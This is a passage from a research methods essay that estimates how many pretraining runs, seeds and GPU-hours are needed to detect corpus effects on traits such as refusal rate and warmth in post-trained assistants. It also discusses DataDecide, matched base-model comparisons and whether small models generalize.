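Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference in refusal rate between two corpora. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a single assistant's score typically differed from its corpus average by 3.44 points. Splitting that variation according to the experiment's estimated variance shares gives standard deviations of about 2.7 points for the pretraining run and 2.1 for the post-training seed. The split is approximate because Chang and colleagues corrected the shares for judge errors but did not correct the 3.44-point figure.

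With *r* pretraining runs per corpus and *s* post-training seeds per run, the standard error of the gap under one recipe is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}\left(2.7^2+\frac{2.1^2}{s}\right)}$$

A comparison has an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level when the true gap is about 2.8 times the standard error, so the standard error must be no more than 1.8 points. Chang and colleagues used about 745 H200 GPU-hours to pretrain a model, 30 to post-train it and 2 to test it.

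| Runs per corpus | Post-training seeds per run | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting 5 points | H200-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.8 | 18% | 1,600 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.9 | 25% | 2,100 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 51% | 4,900 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 | 80% | 9,700 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 90% | 12,900 |

These chances assume that the researchers already know how noisy the runs are. If they have to estimate the noise from the same two corpora, they need about eight runs per corpus instead of six.

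More prompts can't replace the extra runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in a grid world, separates the variation between training seeds from the variation between test maps. With prompts in place of maps, *n* prompts and *m* replies to each, the variance of one assistant's score around the average for its corpus is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}\times\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{nm}$$

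where σ<sub>train</sub> includes the luck of both pretraining and post-training. More prompts reduce the second and third terms but have no effect on the first. Chang and colleagues collected 20 replies to each of 3,212 prompts from every assistant. With 64,240 replies, randomness in the replies could add at most about 0.2 points of error, yet the typical error was still 3.44. A team with one run per corpus would have the 18% chance in the table even with unlimited prompts.

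The full design, with two corpora, eight runs on each, two recipes, three learning rates and two post-training seeds, produces 192 assistants. Assuming the same GPU time per model, it would take about 18,000 H200-hours, a third of them for post-training and testing. The standard error of the interaction would be between 1.1 and 2.2 points, depending on how much of the variation between runs is specific to a recipe.

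All of this depends on noise estimates for one trait in one set of models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found that the number of seeds needed to detect a given difference between speech models fell from five to one when training speech rose from 460 to 960 hours. It also warns that a spread estimated from six runs is accurate only to an order of magnitude. A pilot study could use the repeated Pythia runs that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released in *PolyPythias* (2025). These cover five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, though the smallest models would probably be too weak to show much character.

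### What DataDecide offers

The 75 base models that Chang and colleagues used are public. They come from a suite of 1,050 models that Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues describe in *DataDecide* (2025), with one model for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three pretraining seeds. All three runs on each corpus continue to 100 billion tokens at the largest size, about 1.2 billion parameters, but the second and third runs stop early at smaller sizes. Models of the same size share an architecture and training settings, so differences in size or learning rate can't explain a gap between two of them trained on different corpora.

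Some of the corpora already allow useful experiments. Dolma 1.7, a mixture of web pages, code and other sources, has one version without Flan and another without Reddit. Comparing the full version with the one without Flan would test whether instruction data in pretraining affects character. The version without Reddit would allow a similar test of Reddit data, a plausible source of informal manner and of arguments in which people refuse to back down. There are also three blends of Dolma with DCLM, the filtered web corpus. If DCLM makes assistants warmer than Dolma does, the blends should probably produce intermediate warmth, so testing them would help check a surprising result.

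Three runs per corpus are too few for the 5-point target. With two post-training seeds, they give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points. Even with unlimited seeds, the gap detectable at that rate would be about 6 points. Researchers could add five runs to each of two corpora with about 7,500 H200-hours. Chang and colleagues have shown that adding runs is practical by rebuilding the pretraining from public code and data, starting from the same initial weights as the original models.

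The suite also has confounds. Its C4 corpus comes from an April 2019 web crawl, before ChatGPT existed, while its Falcon corpus includes pages up to June 2023. An assistant built on Falcon might sound more like ChatGPT because the corpus contains ChatGPT's answers. Magnusson and colleagues built another corpus by keeping the 10% of documents rated highest by a filter trained on an early version of Tülu 3's data. Chang and colleagues post-trained on Tülu 3, which may therefore suit that corpus better than the others.

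DataDecide's main limitation is scale. Its models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 860 for Olmo 3 7B and 4,500 for Qwen3-8B-Base. None of them had a separate mid-training stage, but researchers could add one, since 5 billion tokens of identical mid-training would take under 40 H200-hours per model. The corpora are also mostly different selections of general web text, chosen for capability. Even if they had little effect on warmth, a corpus designed to make assistants warm might still work.

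### The cost at 7 billion parameters

Madaan and colleagues repeated a pretraining run ten times at a more realistic size. Each run used 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 GPU-hours. The table uses that figure to estimate the compute for the sixteen pretraining runs of the full design, assuming that compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens.

| Version | Tokens per run | One run | Sixteen runs |
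|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, as in DataDecide | 100 billion | 745 H200-hours | 12,000 H200-hours |
| 7 billion, as in Madaan and colleagues | 210 billion | 15,300 A100-hours | 245,000 A100-hours |
| 7 billion, 100 tokens per parameter | 700 billion | 51,000 A100-hours | 815,000 A100-hours |
| 7 billion, trained as long as Olmo 3 | 6 trillion | 437,000 A100-hours | 7.0 million A100-hours |

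Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 hours on H100 GPUs, which are faster than A100s, for the DataDecide experiments. A laboratory with that much compute could therefore run the second or third version, but almost no one except a large developer could run the fourth.

Fewer runs might be enough at this size. On most of Madaan and colleagues' benchmarks, scores from the ten runs had a standard deviation below 1 point. If refusal rates were equally stable, four runs per corpus would be enough to detect a 5-point difference, which would halve the compute for the second version to about 122,000 A100-hours. But these were capability scores, and the runs differed only in their initial weights, not in the order of their data.

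### The best design with released models

Researchers comparing released models of 7 billion parameters or more usually have only one pretraining run per base, and the bases differ in many ways. They can partly make up for this by testing more base models, perhaps ten from at least five developers. Before any post-training, they should measure each base's trait scores and capability, how many tokens it uses for the same text, how it responds to chat markers, and how well it completes passages from known instruction datasets.

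The selection should include near-matched pairs. Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B trained on almost the same text but have different architectures, so a gap between them shows how much architecture can affect character. Pythia's developers trained two sets of models with the same architectures, one on the original corpus and one on a deduplicated copy, so a gap between those sets shows the effect of changing the text. If the two Olmo models differed by 4 points in warmth after the same recipe, a 5-point gap between Olmo 3 and Qwen3 would be poor evidence about their training text, because architecture alone can produce a gap nearly as large.

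Ten base models, two recipes, four learning rates and two seeds require 160 post-training runs. A full Tülu 3 recipe would take about 200 H200-hours at this size, a rough estimate extrapolated from Chang and colleagues' 30 hours at about 1 billion parameters. At that rate, the total would be 32,000 hours, or about 3,200 if each run used a tenth of the data. Fixed data, new chat markers and limits set in characters rather than tokens matter more here than in the full design, because the base models differ in their tokenizers and their prior exposure to chat data.

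Regression is unlikely to separate these confounds. Ten base models give only ten data points, and effectively fewer if several come from one developer. Controlling for size, tokenizer, amount of pretraining, instruction data and architecture would use up most of the degrees of freedom. It's more informative to report how the trait changes with dose for each base model, and to compare the differences between developers with the differences within near-matched pairs.

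The best possible result would be that assistants built on base A were warmer than those built on base B under both recipes, at every dose and in both test formats, by clearly more than the near-matched pairs differed. This would justify concluding that something about these two released base models makes their assistants differ in warmth under recipes of this kind. It wouldn't show that the pretraining text caused the difference, or that a second pretraining run by the same developer would give the same result.

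### Whether matched models are too unrealistic

An obvious objection to the full design is that nobody uses models like these. They are small, have short pretraining, and lack the mid-training that current developers rely on, so a corpus effect found in them might be absent from a commercial assistant.

The objection is right about the size of the effect. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the protection that safety text gave to refusal fell from 9 points to about half a point as the earlier pretraining got longer. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, introducing a persona early helped much more in the larger model, which had also trained on more text. Since one effect shrank and the other grew, there's no simple rule for extrapolating from a small model to a large one.

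The order of the corpora may carry over to larger models better than the size of the gap between corpora. Magnusson and colleagues found that rankings from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would do better at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons. They used capability benchmarks, though, and the trends for different corpora often crossed as the models grew. Researchers should therefore repeat a character experiment at two or three sizes before assuming that even the order is stable.

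Researchers can also reintroduce mid-training. If half the base models from each corpus go through an identical mid-training stage and half don't, the comparison shows whether mid-training changes the corpus effect. Suppose that without mid-training, models trained on corpus A score 5 points higher on a trait than models trained on corpus B, and that with mid-training they score 1 point higher. A developer would learn that changing the main corpus has little effect on this trait once mid-training follows. Comparing finished models from different companies could not establish this.

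The full design also matches a decision developers face when they choose pretraining data. Magnusson and colleagues describe it as common practice to make this choice by training small models on several candidate corpora. A developer who wants to know whether a new corpus would make the next assistant warmer will probably keep most of the architecture and recipe. The full design tests that change directly, which a comparison between Olmo and Qwen can't do because the two differ in almost everything.
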